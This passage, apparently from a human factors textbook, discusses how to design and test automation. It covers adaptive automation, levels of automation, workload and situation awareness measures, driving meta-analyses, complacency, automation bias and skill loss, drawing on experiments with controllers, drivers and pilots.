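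Their own system used eye tracking and electroencephalography, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Slow brain rhythms tend to strengthen as vigilance falls, and faster ones as it rises. Fourteen professional controllers from Italy's air navigation service, all men, supervised simulated arrivals and departures. At the high level of automation, software planned the arrivals and sent commands to the aircraft, and the controllers had to intervene only in rare conflicts or emergencies. At the low level, they did some of the tasks by hand.

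Each controller worked one scenario at the high level of automation throughout and another in which the system lowered the level when his vigilance fell. Long periods at the high level reduced vigilance, and Di Flumeri and colleagues report that the adaptive version countered this by keeping the controllers more involved. The brain and eye measures, the controllers' performance and their own ratings were all consistent with this.

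This is reasonable evidence that occasional manual work helps, at least among 14 men in a simulator. It is weaker evidence that the trigger mattered, because the comparison was with automation that never changed, so the manual work might have helped whatever prompted it. A third scenario, in which the automation dropped to the low level at fixed times, would have separated the two explanations.

The two examples also change the level of automation in opposite directions. It rises during the take-off because the human is too slow, and falls in the control room because the human has too little to do. In a system with both kinds of trigger, the two could conflict. If a controller's attention has lapsed just as two aircraft come close together, the bodily measure would trigger more manual work and the shortage of time would trigger less. The designer has to decide in advance which trigger takes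 priority. In most such cases it should be the shortage of time, because the other choice gives an urgent problem to a person who isn't ready for it.

Adaptive automation also requires more testing. Even if only one stage can switch between two levels, the designer must evaluate two profiles and the switch in each direction. The operator has to know which level is active, or she may wait for the computer to do something that has become her job. Van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, likewise argue that teams of people and automation need to reallocate tasks as conditions change without losing safety, accountability or the operator's understanding.

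### What a level leaves out

Christopher Miller, a human factors researcher, argued in 2018 that discrete levels lose information about the subtasks within a function. Choosing a treatment, for instance, includes checking for allergies, picking a drug, setting a dose and deciding when to review it. One program might check for allergies automatically and leave the dose to the doctor, while another does the reverse. A reviewer could reasonably rate both as having a medium level of decision automation, but the doctor has to watch for a different mistake with each.

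One reply is to assign levels to the subtasks. *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* starts with a hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a job into tasks and subtasks. It then sets levels for the stages involved in each task. This breakdown would give the two treatment programs visibly different profiles.

Splitting a function into subtasks increases the number of possible designs. With three possible levels, a single treatment function has three possible designs. If the designer splits it into four subtasks, each with three levels, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. She won't test them all, but she needs some reason for leaving out the others. Each subtask still gets a discrete level, so splitting reduces the loss that Miller described without removing it. It makes sense to split a function only where the operator would have to check different things.

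Miller's argument is part of a wider debate about levels of automation, in which other specialists doubt that finer levels are the right remedy. In comments reprinted by EE World, Sheridan wrote that a science of allocating functions between people and machines may be unachievable, and that design will remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. John Lee suggested that considering several perspectives may be more effective than refining the single perspective of who does what. Designers could still use levels to describe a design, but both comments count against expecting them to be able to choose one using a better scale.

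Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, has a more basic objection to the ten-level scale, which assumes that more automation always means less human control. He argues that the two are separate and that a good design can have plenty of both. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and gives the surgeon finer control over an incision than her hands would. He therefore draws automation and human control as two axes. He places airbags and pacemakers at high automation and low control, because nobody has time to intervene, and piano playing at low automation and high control, because the player wants the skill itself. For complex and poorly understood tasks, he wants designers to aim for high levels of both.

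Shneiderman grants that the four stages refine the scale, but he thinks the message is still that full automation is the goal. This criticism is unfair, because the 2000 paper's criteria are partly meant to give designers reasons to stop short of full automation. The stages also allow for much of what he wants. The radar display from the first section, for example, combines high information automation with full human control of decisions. The surgical robot is similar, since the surgeon decides where to cut and the machine helps make the cut.

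Shneiderman's objection does hold within a single stage, because a level doesn't indicate how easily the operator can step in. His own example of excessive automation is MCAS, the flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which suffered two fatal crashes. The user manual didn't mention the software, and pilots weren't trained to override it. If Boeing had documented it and trained pilots to switch it off, pilots would have had much more control over the aircraft at the same level of automation. A designer can allow for this by noting next to each level how the operator finds out what the machine is doing, how she stops it and how long that takes.

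## Testing a design for workload and situation awareness

After proposing a level of automation for a stage, the designer watches people work with it, usually in a simulator. Mental workload and situation awareness are two of the model's four human-performance criteria. Researchers can't observe either one directly, so they infer them from what operators report, how well they do an extra task and what they can recall.

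### Measuring workload

The most common measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that the operator fills in after a task. She rates the task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, how much effort it took, how frustrating it was and how well she thinks she did. Researchers average the six ratings, sometimes weighting each by how much it mattered to the task.

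An average workload score can hide what the automation changed. Suppose a planning tool cuts mental demand from 70 to 40, but its awkward menus raise frustration from 20 to 50. The average stays the same, although the designer has solved one problem and created another that she could probably fix. A single rating at the end of a session also combines its quiet and busy periods. Vasta and Biondi (2025) caution in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that self-ratings often don't match behavioural and physiological measures.

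A secondary task measures workload without relying on the operator's opinion. She does a second, simple job alongside the main one, and researchers assume that her performance on it reflects her spare mental capacity. In driving research, the standard version is the detection response task, in which the driver responds to a light, sound or vibration every three to five seconds. Researchers normally treat slower or missed responses as a sign of higher workload.

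Slow responses are ambiguous, though, because a driver with too little to do may also react slowly. The extra task can also distort the test. An operator may neglect the main job to do it, so researchers have to score both. If the automation leaves her with almost nothing to do, the extra task may keep her more alert than she would be at work.

Bodily measures such as heart rate, pupil size and brain activity need no extra task, but they also respond to things other than workload. Different measures can also disagree. In one of the driving studies that Vasta and Biondi reviewed, Stapel and colleagues (2019) tested 16 drivers on real roads. With the automation on, the drivers rated their workload lower, responded more slowly to the detection task and had the same heart rate. A reviewer with only the questionnaire would conclude that workload had fallen, while one with only the detection task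 might conclude that it had risen. It is therefore worth using at least two kinds of measure and deciding beforehand how to interpret a disagreement.

How long people use the automation matters too. For David Kaber's doctoral thesis, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, 30 people ran a simulation while monitoring gauges as a secondary task. Kaber compared five levels of automation and varied the share of the session during which the automation was on, from none to all. The share affected rated workload and gauge monitoring, but the level had little effect on either. A workload result for a given level is therefore of little use unless the test also matches how long operators will use the automation.

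### Why automation lowers workload, and when it raises it

Parasuraman and colleagues expected well-designed information automation to reduce workload by organising and integrating information and making predictions for the operator. All three tasks use working memory, which holds only a few items at once. With an integrated display, for example, an operator doesn't have to remember one reading while looking for another.

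Prediction can save a lot of work. A controller with 12 aircraft has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs that could come into conflict. She rules out most of them at a glance, but she has to keep doing it as the aircraft move. A reliable tool that picks out three pairs lets her concentrate on those, but it saves her very little work if she doesn't trust it and checks the other 63 anyway.

Automation can increase workload when it is difficult to start and engage or requires a lot of data entry. Parasuraman and colleagues call such automation "clumsy", a term from the aviation researcher Earl Wiener. Working out how to engage the system adds mental work, and typing adds physical work.

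Timing makes this worse when automation reduces work in quiet periods and adds it in busy ones. A flight computer, for example, may need little attention during the cruise but take many keystrokes to reprogram when a controller changes the landing runway. With invented figures, suppose the pilot's workload falls from 30 to 20 during 50 minutes of cruise but rises from 60 to 80 during the 10 minutes of approach. Her average over the hour falls from 35 to 30, which looks like an improvement even though the hardest part of the flight has become harder. The reviewer should therefore measure workload separately in the busy periods, and should have operators set up and change the automation themselves. If the experimenter switches it on before the test begins, the results won't show how clumsy it is to use.

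Operators also avoid some of this workload by leaving the automation off when it doesn't suit them. Cooper and colleagues (2023), in another study from Vasta and Biondi's review, had 30 people drive partially automated cars for six to eight weeks. The drivers showed more signs of fatigue when they were told to keep the automation on than when they could choose. A test that forces people to use a function may therefore overstate the workload it will cause, at least if they can choose whether to use it in the real job.

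### Partially automated driving

Research on cars provides the largest body of evidence on how workload changes when a person goes from operating a machine to supervising it. A partially automated car steers and controls its speed in some conditions, but the driver must keep watching and be ready to take over. In the four-stage model, the car selects and carries out most routine actions, and the driver checks them.

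Vasta and Biondi pooled 41 articles, covering 47 experiments and 1,482 participants, that compared partially automated driving with manual driving. Nineteen of the articles reported tests on real roads and 22 used simulators. To combine different measures, they calculated standardised mean changes, which express each difference relative to the variation in the data. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the table, a positive number means the measured quantity was higher during manual driving, and a negative number means it was higher during partially automated driving.

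| Outcome | Standardised change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, all measures | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.15 |
| Workload, self-ratings | 0.23 | −0.04 to 0.49 |
| Workload, physiological measures | −0.03 | −0.17 to 0.12 |
| Workload, behavioural measures | −0.13 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Looking away from the road and other driving-related areas | −0.51 | −0.73 to −0.29 |
| Doing other things while driving | −0.28 | −0.51 to −0.05 |

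Overall, workload hardly differed. The interval for all measures excludes even a change conventionally called small. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias, which occurs when studies without a significant result are less likely to be published. They argue that this bias makes a real difference in workload even less likely.

But the overall figure averages measures that had opposite tendencies, and the result differed significantly by type of measure. Nine of the ten behavioural results were reaction times on the detection task. If drivers reacted slowly because supervising bored them, the small negative figure indicates too little workload, and averaging it with the self-ratings makes no sense. The pooled data can't show which interpretation is right.

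The self-ratings depended on whether the drivers had another task. In the five studies that added one in both modes, drivers rated manual driving as clearly more demanding than supervising the automation, with a change of 0.58. In the twelve studies without one, they rated the two about equally demanding, with a change of 0.06. A reviewer who tests a controller's tool without the usual telephone calls and coordination could therefore miss a real benefit.

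The change in where drivers looked is better established than the change in other activities, since it was larger and showed no sign of publication bias. The result for other activities came mostly from three simulator samples, with an effect size of 0.76, and there was no significant change in the road studies.

An earlier review reported a much larger drop in workload. In *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014) combined 32 studies in which drivers rated their workload from 0 to 100. The mean rating was 43.5 for manual driving, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control and 22.7 for highly automated driving. Adaptive cruise control manages only the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, while highly automated driving also includes steering. These are unweighted means, so a small study counted as much as a large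 one.

The two reviews' findings are closer than they seem. De Winter and colleagues used only self-ratings, mostly from simulators, and their largest reduction came from cars that allowed the driver to attend to something else. A partially automated car also takes over steering and speed, but the driver still has to watch the road. The comparison suggests that workload falls substantially when automation removes the duty to monitor, and much less when it removes only physical control. A designer who justifies a higher level of automation by promising lower workload therefore has to say whether the operator may stop monitoring, because the promise is doubtful if she may not.

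### Measuring situation awareness

An operator can have a comfortable workload and still not know what is going on. The usual test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers run a simulation, freeze it at a moment the operator can't predict, and hide the displays. They ask her questions about the situation, restart the simulation, and compare her answers with what was happening when it froze. The questions cover perception, comprehension and prediction. For example, an air traffic controller might be asked to give one aircraft's altitude, say which flight is most urgent, and name the two that will come too close to each other in the next few minutes.

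The alternative is to ask the operator to rate her own awareness. This is easier, but a controller who hasn't noticed an aircraft doesn't know she has missed it, and may give herself a high rating. Ratings made at the end of a run also tend to reflect how well the run went.

SAGAT avoids this problem, but it measures what the operator remembers. If she can find an aircraft's height on the display in half a second, she may have no reason to memorise it, and a wrong answer is weak evidence of how well she would control the traffic. The result also depends on the choice of questions, and the operator may learn from them what to watch for before the next freeze. Because the method requires pausing the task, researchers use it in simulators rather than in live operations.

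A total score can mislead in the same way as an overall workload score. Operators might answer 70 per cent of the questions correctly with each of two designs, but forget exact heights with one and be unable to say which aircraft are about to conflict with the other. The second problem is far more dangerous, so the reviewer should look at the three kinds of question separately.

### How automation affects awareness

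Parasuraman and colleagues give two reasons why decision automation can reduce situation awareness. The first is that people notice changes less when another agent, machine or human, makes them. A pilot who changes course herself expects the results because she planned the turn, but if a computer changes course, she has to detect the turn from the display while doing other things. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) cites a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine, hiding the problem from the crew for as long as it stayed in control. The aircraft then fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

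The other reason is that an operator who doesn't make the decisions stops evaluating the evidence for them. A controller who must choose which aircraft to turn has to compare their speeds, heights and destinations. If a computer reliably makes that choice, she can do her job without comparing them, so she loses her clear picture of this information even though it is still on the display.

Automating information analysis doesn't have the same effect, because the operator still needs the result to make her decision. It may even improve her awareness. The converging runway display aid, for example, gives a controller a prediction she might not have had time to make herself. The benefit depends on the analysis being right and on her seeing enough of the underlying data to notice when it's wrong.

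A recent experiment loosely fits this account. In *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*, Pei, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested 30 men in a simulated armoured vehicle, measuring awareness by pausing the simulation to ask questions and by collecting self-ratings. They report lower awareness with a higher level of automation, which took over steps such as selecting and loading ammunition, than with a low level. Because the higher level automated both a decision and an action, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either stage. Pei and colleagues also conclude that experienced operators were more aware than beginners, although their own test found no statistically significant difference. This is a reason to treat their other conclusions cautiously.

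### Experiments on intermediate levels

If passivity is the problem, a level of automation that keeps the operator involved should preserve more of her awareness than full automation. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested this with a navigation task in which an expert system could help choose the route. They compared five arrangements: no help, a recommendation, a decision that needed the person's consent, a decision the person could veto, and full automation. These correspond roughly to levels 1, 4, 5, 6 and 10 of the original scale.

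When the expert system failed, people with lower situation awareness also took longer to decide for themselves. The loss of awareness depended on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris considered several causes, including lapses of vigilance, complacency and changes in feedback, and concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely. Their result supports intermediate levels of decision automation and is close to what Parasuraman and colleagues would predict.

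*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports a later experiment that complicated the earlier findings. Kaber and Endsley's 1997 paper appears to describe the same study in detail. Thirty university students watched coloured boxes of different sizes move towards the centre of a screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre. There were always too many boxes to deal with, so the students had to plan which to handle and in what order.

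The experiment compared ten levels of automation. Each level assigned four functions (monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and implementing it) to the person, the computer or both. This scale differs from the ten levels of Sheridan and Verplank. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times and the student had to work manually for a minute. The other two had three SAGAT freezes each.

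The table shows six of the ten levels with the results that Kaber and Endsley singled out.

| Level | Generates options | Selects | Implements | Notable results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Most boxes missed |
| 2. Action support | Human | Human | Both | High number of boxes processed |
| 3. Batch processing | Human | Human | Computer | High number of boxes processed; poor recovery after a failure |
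| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Human | Computer | Few boxes missed |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer | Few boxes missed; better comprehension; poor recovery |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better comprehension |

No single level was best on every measure. Students processed the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they made the plan and the computer helped carry it out. They were best at keeping boxes from reaching the centre at levels 7 and 8. They recovered badly from failures at level 3, but better at levels where they still took part in implementation. Kaber and Endsley think that students who could queue boxes in advance concentrated on future tasks and paid too little attention to current ones.

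Performance was significantly worse when the student and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone, possibly because the student had to think of options and also read and compare the computer's. Advice to keep the human involved is therefore poor unless the designer also specifies what the human will do.

The awareness results are the hardest to reconcile with the 2000 model. Students understood the state of the task better at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the computer selected the option or helped to select it, than at the other levels, including manual control. Their answers to the questions on perception and prediction did not differ significantly between levels. Endsley and Kaber also found that workload was lower when the computer selected the option.

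This seems to contradict the claim that decision automation reduces awareness, but the students were under constant time pressure. Kaber and Endsley suggest that selecting and monitoring left them too little time to take in the display. If so, automation gives the operator more time to look at the display but less reason to evaluate what she sees. The extra time may matter more in a busy task, while an operator with time to spare gains little from it and still has less reason to evaluate the information.

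De Winter and colleagues found something similar in driving. Both kinds of automation could improve situation awareness compared with manual driving when drivers were motivated or told to look for objects around them. Awareness got worse when drivers were busy with other tasks, so the attention that automation frees doesn't necessarily go to the situation.

The box experiment is weak evidence about the exact order of its levels. Thirty students had two awareness trials each, which gives 60 trials, or six per level if spread evenly. The students also worked for only minutes at a time, too briefly to become bored or learn to rely on the computer as operators do over months. The general results are more useful because they depend on which function the computer took over, not on the level's number. Help with implementation improved routine performance but made recovery harder when it removed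 the person from the action, and help with selection reduced workload.

### When workload improves and awareness suffers

Suppose a tool for resolving conflicts between aircraft reduces controllers' workload ratings from 65 to 45, but their correct answers to the freeze questions fall from 80 to 60 per cent. The model doesn't specify how to weight workload against situation awareness, so the reviewer can't simply add up the results.

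She should first find out when the workload relief occurs. If it comes in quiet periods, the controllers didn't need it, and it doesn't justify the loss of awareness. If it comes at the busiest times, a lower level of automation might leave them so overloaded that their awareness suffers anyway. She should compare the two levels in heavy traffic before assuming that the lower one is safer.

Next, the designer can look for the same reduction in workload from automating an earlier stage. A controller may spend much of their effort predicting conflicts and relatively little choosing instructions to resolve them. A better prediction display would then reduce the workload, and the controller would still choose the instructions and so have a reason to study the traffic. If tests show that this doesn't work, for instance because the choice is the bottleneck, the designer could keep the higher level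 of decision automation and improve the display so that controllers can see what the computer changed and why.

If the conflict remains, the reviewer should make the automation fail without warning during the test and measure whether controllers take over correctly in the time available. The freeze questions can't replace this trial, because students at level 8 of the box experiment understood the task better than at most other levels but still recovered badly when the computer stopped. Where safety depends on the controller as a backup, the reviewer should reject any level at which she can't take over in time, however much it reduces her workload. If she can take over in time at both levels, the reviewer can accept the higher one for its lower workload, but should record the loss of awareness so that the designer can reconsider if a later change leaves less time to respond.

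## Testing a design for complacency

The next criterion is complacency, which means monitoring the automation less than its reliability warrants. Complacency is harder to test for than workload because an operator can miss a failure for several other reasons.

### When a missed failure counts as complacency

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified belief that all is well. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) begins its review of the research with this definition. The definition is of little use in a test because nobody can observe self-satisfaction directly.

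Later definitions of complacency focus on behaviour. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019), these definitions generally share three elements: a person is monitoring an automated system, she monitors it less often than she should, and performance suffers as a result. A missed failure shows only that performance suffered. Merritt and colleagues consider it somewhat circular to infer complacency from the error alone, because the error is then the only evidence for its supposed cause.

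Before the test, the reviewer therefore needs to set a standard for how often the operator should look. Suppose a fault stays visible for 10 seconds and a single glance is enough to recognise it. An operator who looks every 10 seconds will catch every fault, and one who looks every 20 seconds will catch about half. If the operator looks every 20 seconds because her other duties leave no time to look more often, the design is responsible for the faults she misses. If she has time to look every 10 seconds but looks only once a minute, she is complacent and will catch about one fault in six.

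Accident investigators rarely have such a standard. Gawron describes an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 aviation incidents, in which failure to monitor was the main problem with situation awareness. The most common reason was distraction by another task, which the analysis counted separately from over-reliance on automation. Her example of distraction is the 1972 Eastern Air Lines crash near Miami, in which the crew were busy with a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice that the aircraft was descending. A standard might have required one of them to keep watching the instruments. Without one, calling the crew complacent adds little beyond saying that they missed the descent.

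### The 1993 experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. The two experiments involved 40 people using a flight simulation. An earlier report to the US Navy, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), gives more detail on the multi-task experiment, which involved 24 adults.

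Participants did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and supervised a computer that monitored four gauges. In every ten-minute block, 16 faults pushed a pointer away from the middle of its gauge. When the computer detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the gauge within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

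The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel. They also told them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

| Automation | Faults the computer caught in each block | Faults left for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 of 16 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Variable reliability | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |

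Half of the people with constant automation had the high level and half had the low level, so they faced an average of 4.5 missed faults per block, the same as the people with variable automation.

In the first block, the two groups did not differ significantly. In all 11 later blocks, the variable group caught significantly more of the faults the computer missed. Its detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. According to the 1993 paper, the large difference emerged after about 20 minutes of automated operation. For the last 20 minutes of the experiment, the researchers switched off the gauge automation. The constant group then improved but still did worse than the variable group, although both groups had detected faults well by hand during training.

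Constant high and constant low reliability produced no significant difference, which surprised the researchers. They had predicted that consistency would matter, reasoning that people form an early opinion of a machine whose reliability doesn't change and then stop reconsidering it. But with only 24 participants split among several conditions, the experiment was too small to show that the level of reliability is unimportant. Merritt and colleagues cite another experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

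Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring gauges was their only task, whether reliability was constant or variable. The participants could evidently see the failures, but they missed them when they also had to manage a joystick and fuel pumps.

The experiments don't fully meet the stricter definition of complacency, because the researchers measured how many failures people missed, not how often they checked the gauges. The variable group still provides a rough standard. It had the same gauges, manual work and average number of failures, and the Navy report found no significant difference between the groups on the other tasks. So the constant group could probably have caught more failures without neglecting anything else.

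### Competition for attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains complacency by how people divide their attention. An operator with both manual and automated tasks tends to favour the manual ones, because the target drifts as soon as she lets go of the joystick, while usually nothing happens if she ignores the gauges.

This explains why complacency is greatest when automation is highly reliable but imperfect. If the machine is right 60 per cent of the time, 40 of every 100 checks find an error, and the operator has good reason to keep checking. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, 99 of every 100 checks find nothing, and each takes time from another task that requires her attention. If it were always right, there would be no failures to miss. Checking less may be rational, as Merritt and colleagues note, so telling operators to be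 more careful doesn't address the cause.

A more reliable machine can be safer even if its operator misses a larger share of its errors. Suppose that in 1,000 cases one machine makes 100 errors and its operator misses 20 per cent of them, while a better machine makes 10 errors and its operator misses 60 per cent. The first operator misses 20 errors and the second misses 6. The reviewer should therefore report both the proportion and the total number of failures missed.

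Eye-tracking evidence supports the attention account. In studies that Merritt and colleagues review, people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated task. But when other researchers moved that task to the centre of the screen, complacency remained. An operator can apparently look at a gauge while thinking about another task, so eye-tracking records may overstate how much she monitored.

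Experience offers limited protection against complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Gawron describes an experiment by Victor Riley in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid the whole time it was failing. A designer who tests only students may misjudge the size of the effect, but she can't assume it will disappear when professionals use the system.

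Some people may be more prone to complacency than others. In another study that Gawron reviews, Prinzel and colleagues gave 40 students a questionnaire on their attitudes to automation. Those with high scores for "complacency potential" were worse both at monitoring an automated system and at tracking a target by hand. The students' scores also correlated strongly (0.71) with how often they reported everyday lapses of attention. The questionnaire may therefore have measured general inattention, and a hospital or airline would be unwise to use it to decide who should supervise a machine.

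### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without adequately checking the information behind it. It leads to errors of commission, in which an operator acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which she fails to act because the machine did not prompt her. If the treatment program recommends a drug to which the sepsis patient is allergic and the doctor orders it, she makes an error of commission. She makes an error of omission if the program doesn't flag another patient who is getting worse and she doesn't look at his readings.

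In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley grouped monitoring failures and biased decisions as results of relying too much on automation. Parasuraman and Manzey go further, treating complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central. In both, the operator has information that would reveal the machine's error but doesn't give it enough attention.

They also conclude that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The bias matters most at level 5 of decision selection, where the computer acts only if the operator agrees. Her approval is an independent check on the computer only if she examines the evidence. If the computer is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and she approves 90 per cent of its errors, the approval step reduces wrong actions only from 2 per cent to 1.8 per cent. A second approver won't necessarily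 help much, because she may rely on the same advice.

A test should include both wrong advice and missing advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues associate wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. They study the first failure after a long run of correct operation. A reviewer should care most about this failure, because once operators know that the machine can fail, they are likely to watch it more closely.

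### Cues that point the wrong way

Complacency can affect the automated information stages as well as automated decisions, so a designer has to consider it in both cases. A highlight or an arrow shows the operator where to look, and implies that she needn't look elsewhere.

Military studies of targeting found this problem at the stage of information acquisition. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Yeh and Wickens in which soldiers searched for targets with a cue that was right 85 per cent of the time. The cue appeared either on a hand-held display or as an arrow on a head-mounted display, over the soldier's view of the scene. The arrow helped more than the hand-held cue when it was right, but did more harm when it pointed at something that was not a target. In this and a related study, head-mounted cues also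 made people less likely to notice more important threats that had no cue.

Those threats were clearly visible. The 2000 model's case for highlighting information rather than filtering it is still sound, but these studies show that keeping the raw data visible does not ensure that anyone will look at it.

Warden and colleagues tested imperfect cues with 56 psychology students wearing augmented-reality headsets. On each trial, a student studied a picture of an object made of coloured toy blocks for five seconds, then looked for the object among 48 similar ones around a room. Depending on the trial, an arrow pointed to the object, a small map marked its position, or an icon kept its picture in view. The cues were always right for half the students. For the other half, they were wrong on 17 per cent of trials, and the researchers warned these students beforehand that the cues might not be fully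 reliable.

On a wrong trial, a look-alike replaced the real target, and the correct response was to report that the target was absent.

| Cue | Accuracy when the cue was right | Accuracy when the cue was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
| Icon | 80% | 43% |

When the cue was wrong, the map gave nearly the same results as the arrow. Students with no cue were right about 65 per cent of the time. Students with a cue took longer to respond when it was wrong, so they probably had some doubts, but most of those with an arrow still chose the look-alike.

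Warden and colleagues conclude that the most effective cue also produced the strongest automation bias. The comparison between the arrow and the icon is less direct than this suggests, because on a wrong trial the arrow gave false information by pointing at the look-alike, whereas the icon still showed the correct picture of an object that was no longer in the room. Each student had only two wrong trials with each type of cue, or 56 per type in total.

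The icon's advantage still has a practical use. All the students could see the 48 objects, but only those with the icon could compare the object in front of them with a picture of what it was supposed to look like. Those with the arrow had to rely on memory. A designer who wants operators to catch a wrong cue should therefore put the information needed to check the cue beside it. For a highlighted aircraft, this might be the height and heading that caused the computer to highlight it.

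Even so, students were more accurate overall with the imperfect cues than with no cue. The case against a cue depends on what happens when it is wrong and how serious the consequences are. Other experiments have directly addressed the separate question of whether bad recommendations do more harm than bad information.

### Does complacency explain anything?

In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel used complacency as their main example of a concept that sounds scientific but explains very little. They made three objections. Researchers who call a missed failure complacency replace one label with another instead of breaking the behaviour down into measurable parts. The claim also cannot be disproved, because any missed failure can count as evidence for it. And people readily apply the idea to situations it was never meant to cover. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted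 researchers to describe how people perform and put less weight on supposed mental states.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in a 2008 paper defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that a large body of experiments supports these concepts, that researchers can measure them through behaviour, bodily responses and self-ratings, and that each is distinct from performance. They also rejected the charge that the concepts could not be disproved.

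Dekker and Hollnagel are right about many accident reports. If an investigator writes that the crew missed the warning because they were complacent, and the only evidence of complacency is that they missed it, she has explained nothing. The objection also partly applies to the 1993 experiments, which inferred complacency from missed failures.

But those experiments made predictions that could have been wrong. The researchers expected operators to miss more failures under constant reliability than under variable reliability, with the groups starting out level and then diverging. If the groups had performed equally throughout, the results would have counted against the theory. Eye tracking has since added a measure that doesn't depend on whether the operator missed anything, which answers much of the charge of relabelling. The 2008 reply is less direct on complacency than on the three concepts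 it was written to defend, since an operator may trust a machine completely and still check it, or distrust it and be too busy to look.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* acknowledges that strong psychological theory had lagged behind knowledge of when complacency occurs, which is close to part of Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint. It responds with a computer model, built from simple connected units, that reproduces the main findings, including the decline in monitoring, the effect of variable reliability and the benefit of returning control to the operator from time to time. Because such a network can't be self-satisfied, the pattern evidently doesn't require a character flaw in the operator.

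The designer can accept most of the objection and still run the test. She needs to know how often operators check the machine, which failures they miss and what they are doing at the time. She can call one pattern in those results "complacency" for convenience, as long as she doesn't present the name as the cause.

### Signs in the test data

The test has to last long enough for complacency to appear. In the 1993 experiments, the large difference emerged only after about 20 minutes, so a ten-minute demonstration would have missed it. The operators also need to carry out their other usual duties during the test, and the reviewer needs a comparison run in which the operators only monitor.

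| Pattern in the data | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Operators miss the failure even when monitoring is their only task | The display makes the failure too hard to see |
| They catch it as their only task but miss it with their usual duties, and had no time to look | The workload is too high for the monitoring the design requires |
| They had time to look, but checked less and less often and then missed the failure | Complacency |
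| They accept wrong advice as quickly as correct advice | They are not checking the advice |
| They hesitate over wrong advice and then accept it | They have doubts but lack the information or time to resolve them |
| They deal well with highlighted items but miss hazards elsewhere on the display | The cue is drawing attention away from the rest of the data |

Reviewers can supplement eye tracking with a log of which displays the operator opens, which takes little effort to collect. If the raw readings are one click away and she stops opening them after the first hour, the reviewers have evidence, before any failure occurs, that she is checking less.

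The hardest part of testing is getting enough first failures, because each operator can supply only one. If 20 controllers take part and all of them catch the first failure, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, using the usual 95 per cent upper limit. A small test can therefore expose a serious complacency problem but can't show that operators will reliably catch the automation's rare errors.

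## Testing a design for skill loss

Skill loss is the last of the model's four human-performance criteria and usually the slowest to appear. Complacency can set in within half an hour, but an air traffic controller's skill at separating aircraft takes longer than an afternoon to fade. The simulator sessions that designers use to test the other criteria are therefore too short to reveal skill loss.

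Parasuraman and colleagues argue that if a machine always makes a decision for an operator, she stops practising it and her skill decays. While the machine works, nobody notices the loss, because her skill no longer affects the result. The loss becomes apparent when the machine fails and she has to decide for herself.

### The cases left to the operator

The cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate most of the work and leave the operator with whatever they could not automate. The operator no longer practises her skills on the job, but she still has to step in on the rare occasions when it matters most. Bainbridge concluded that such an operator needs more training than before.

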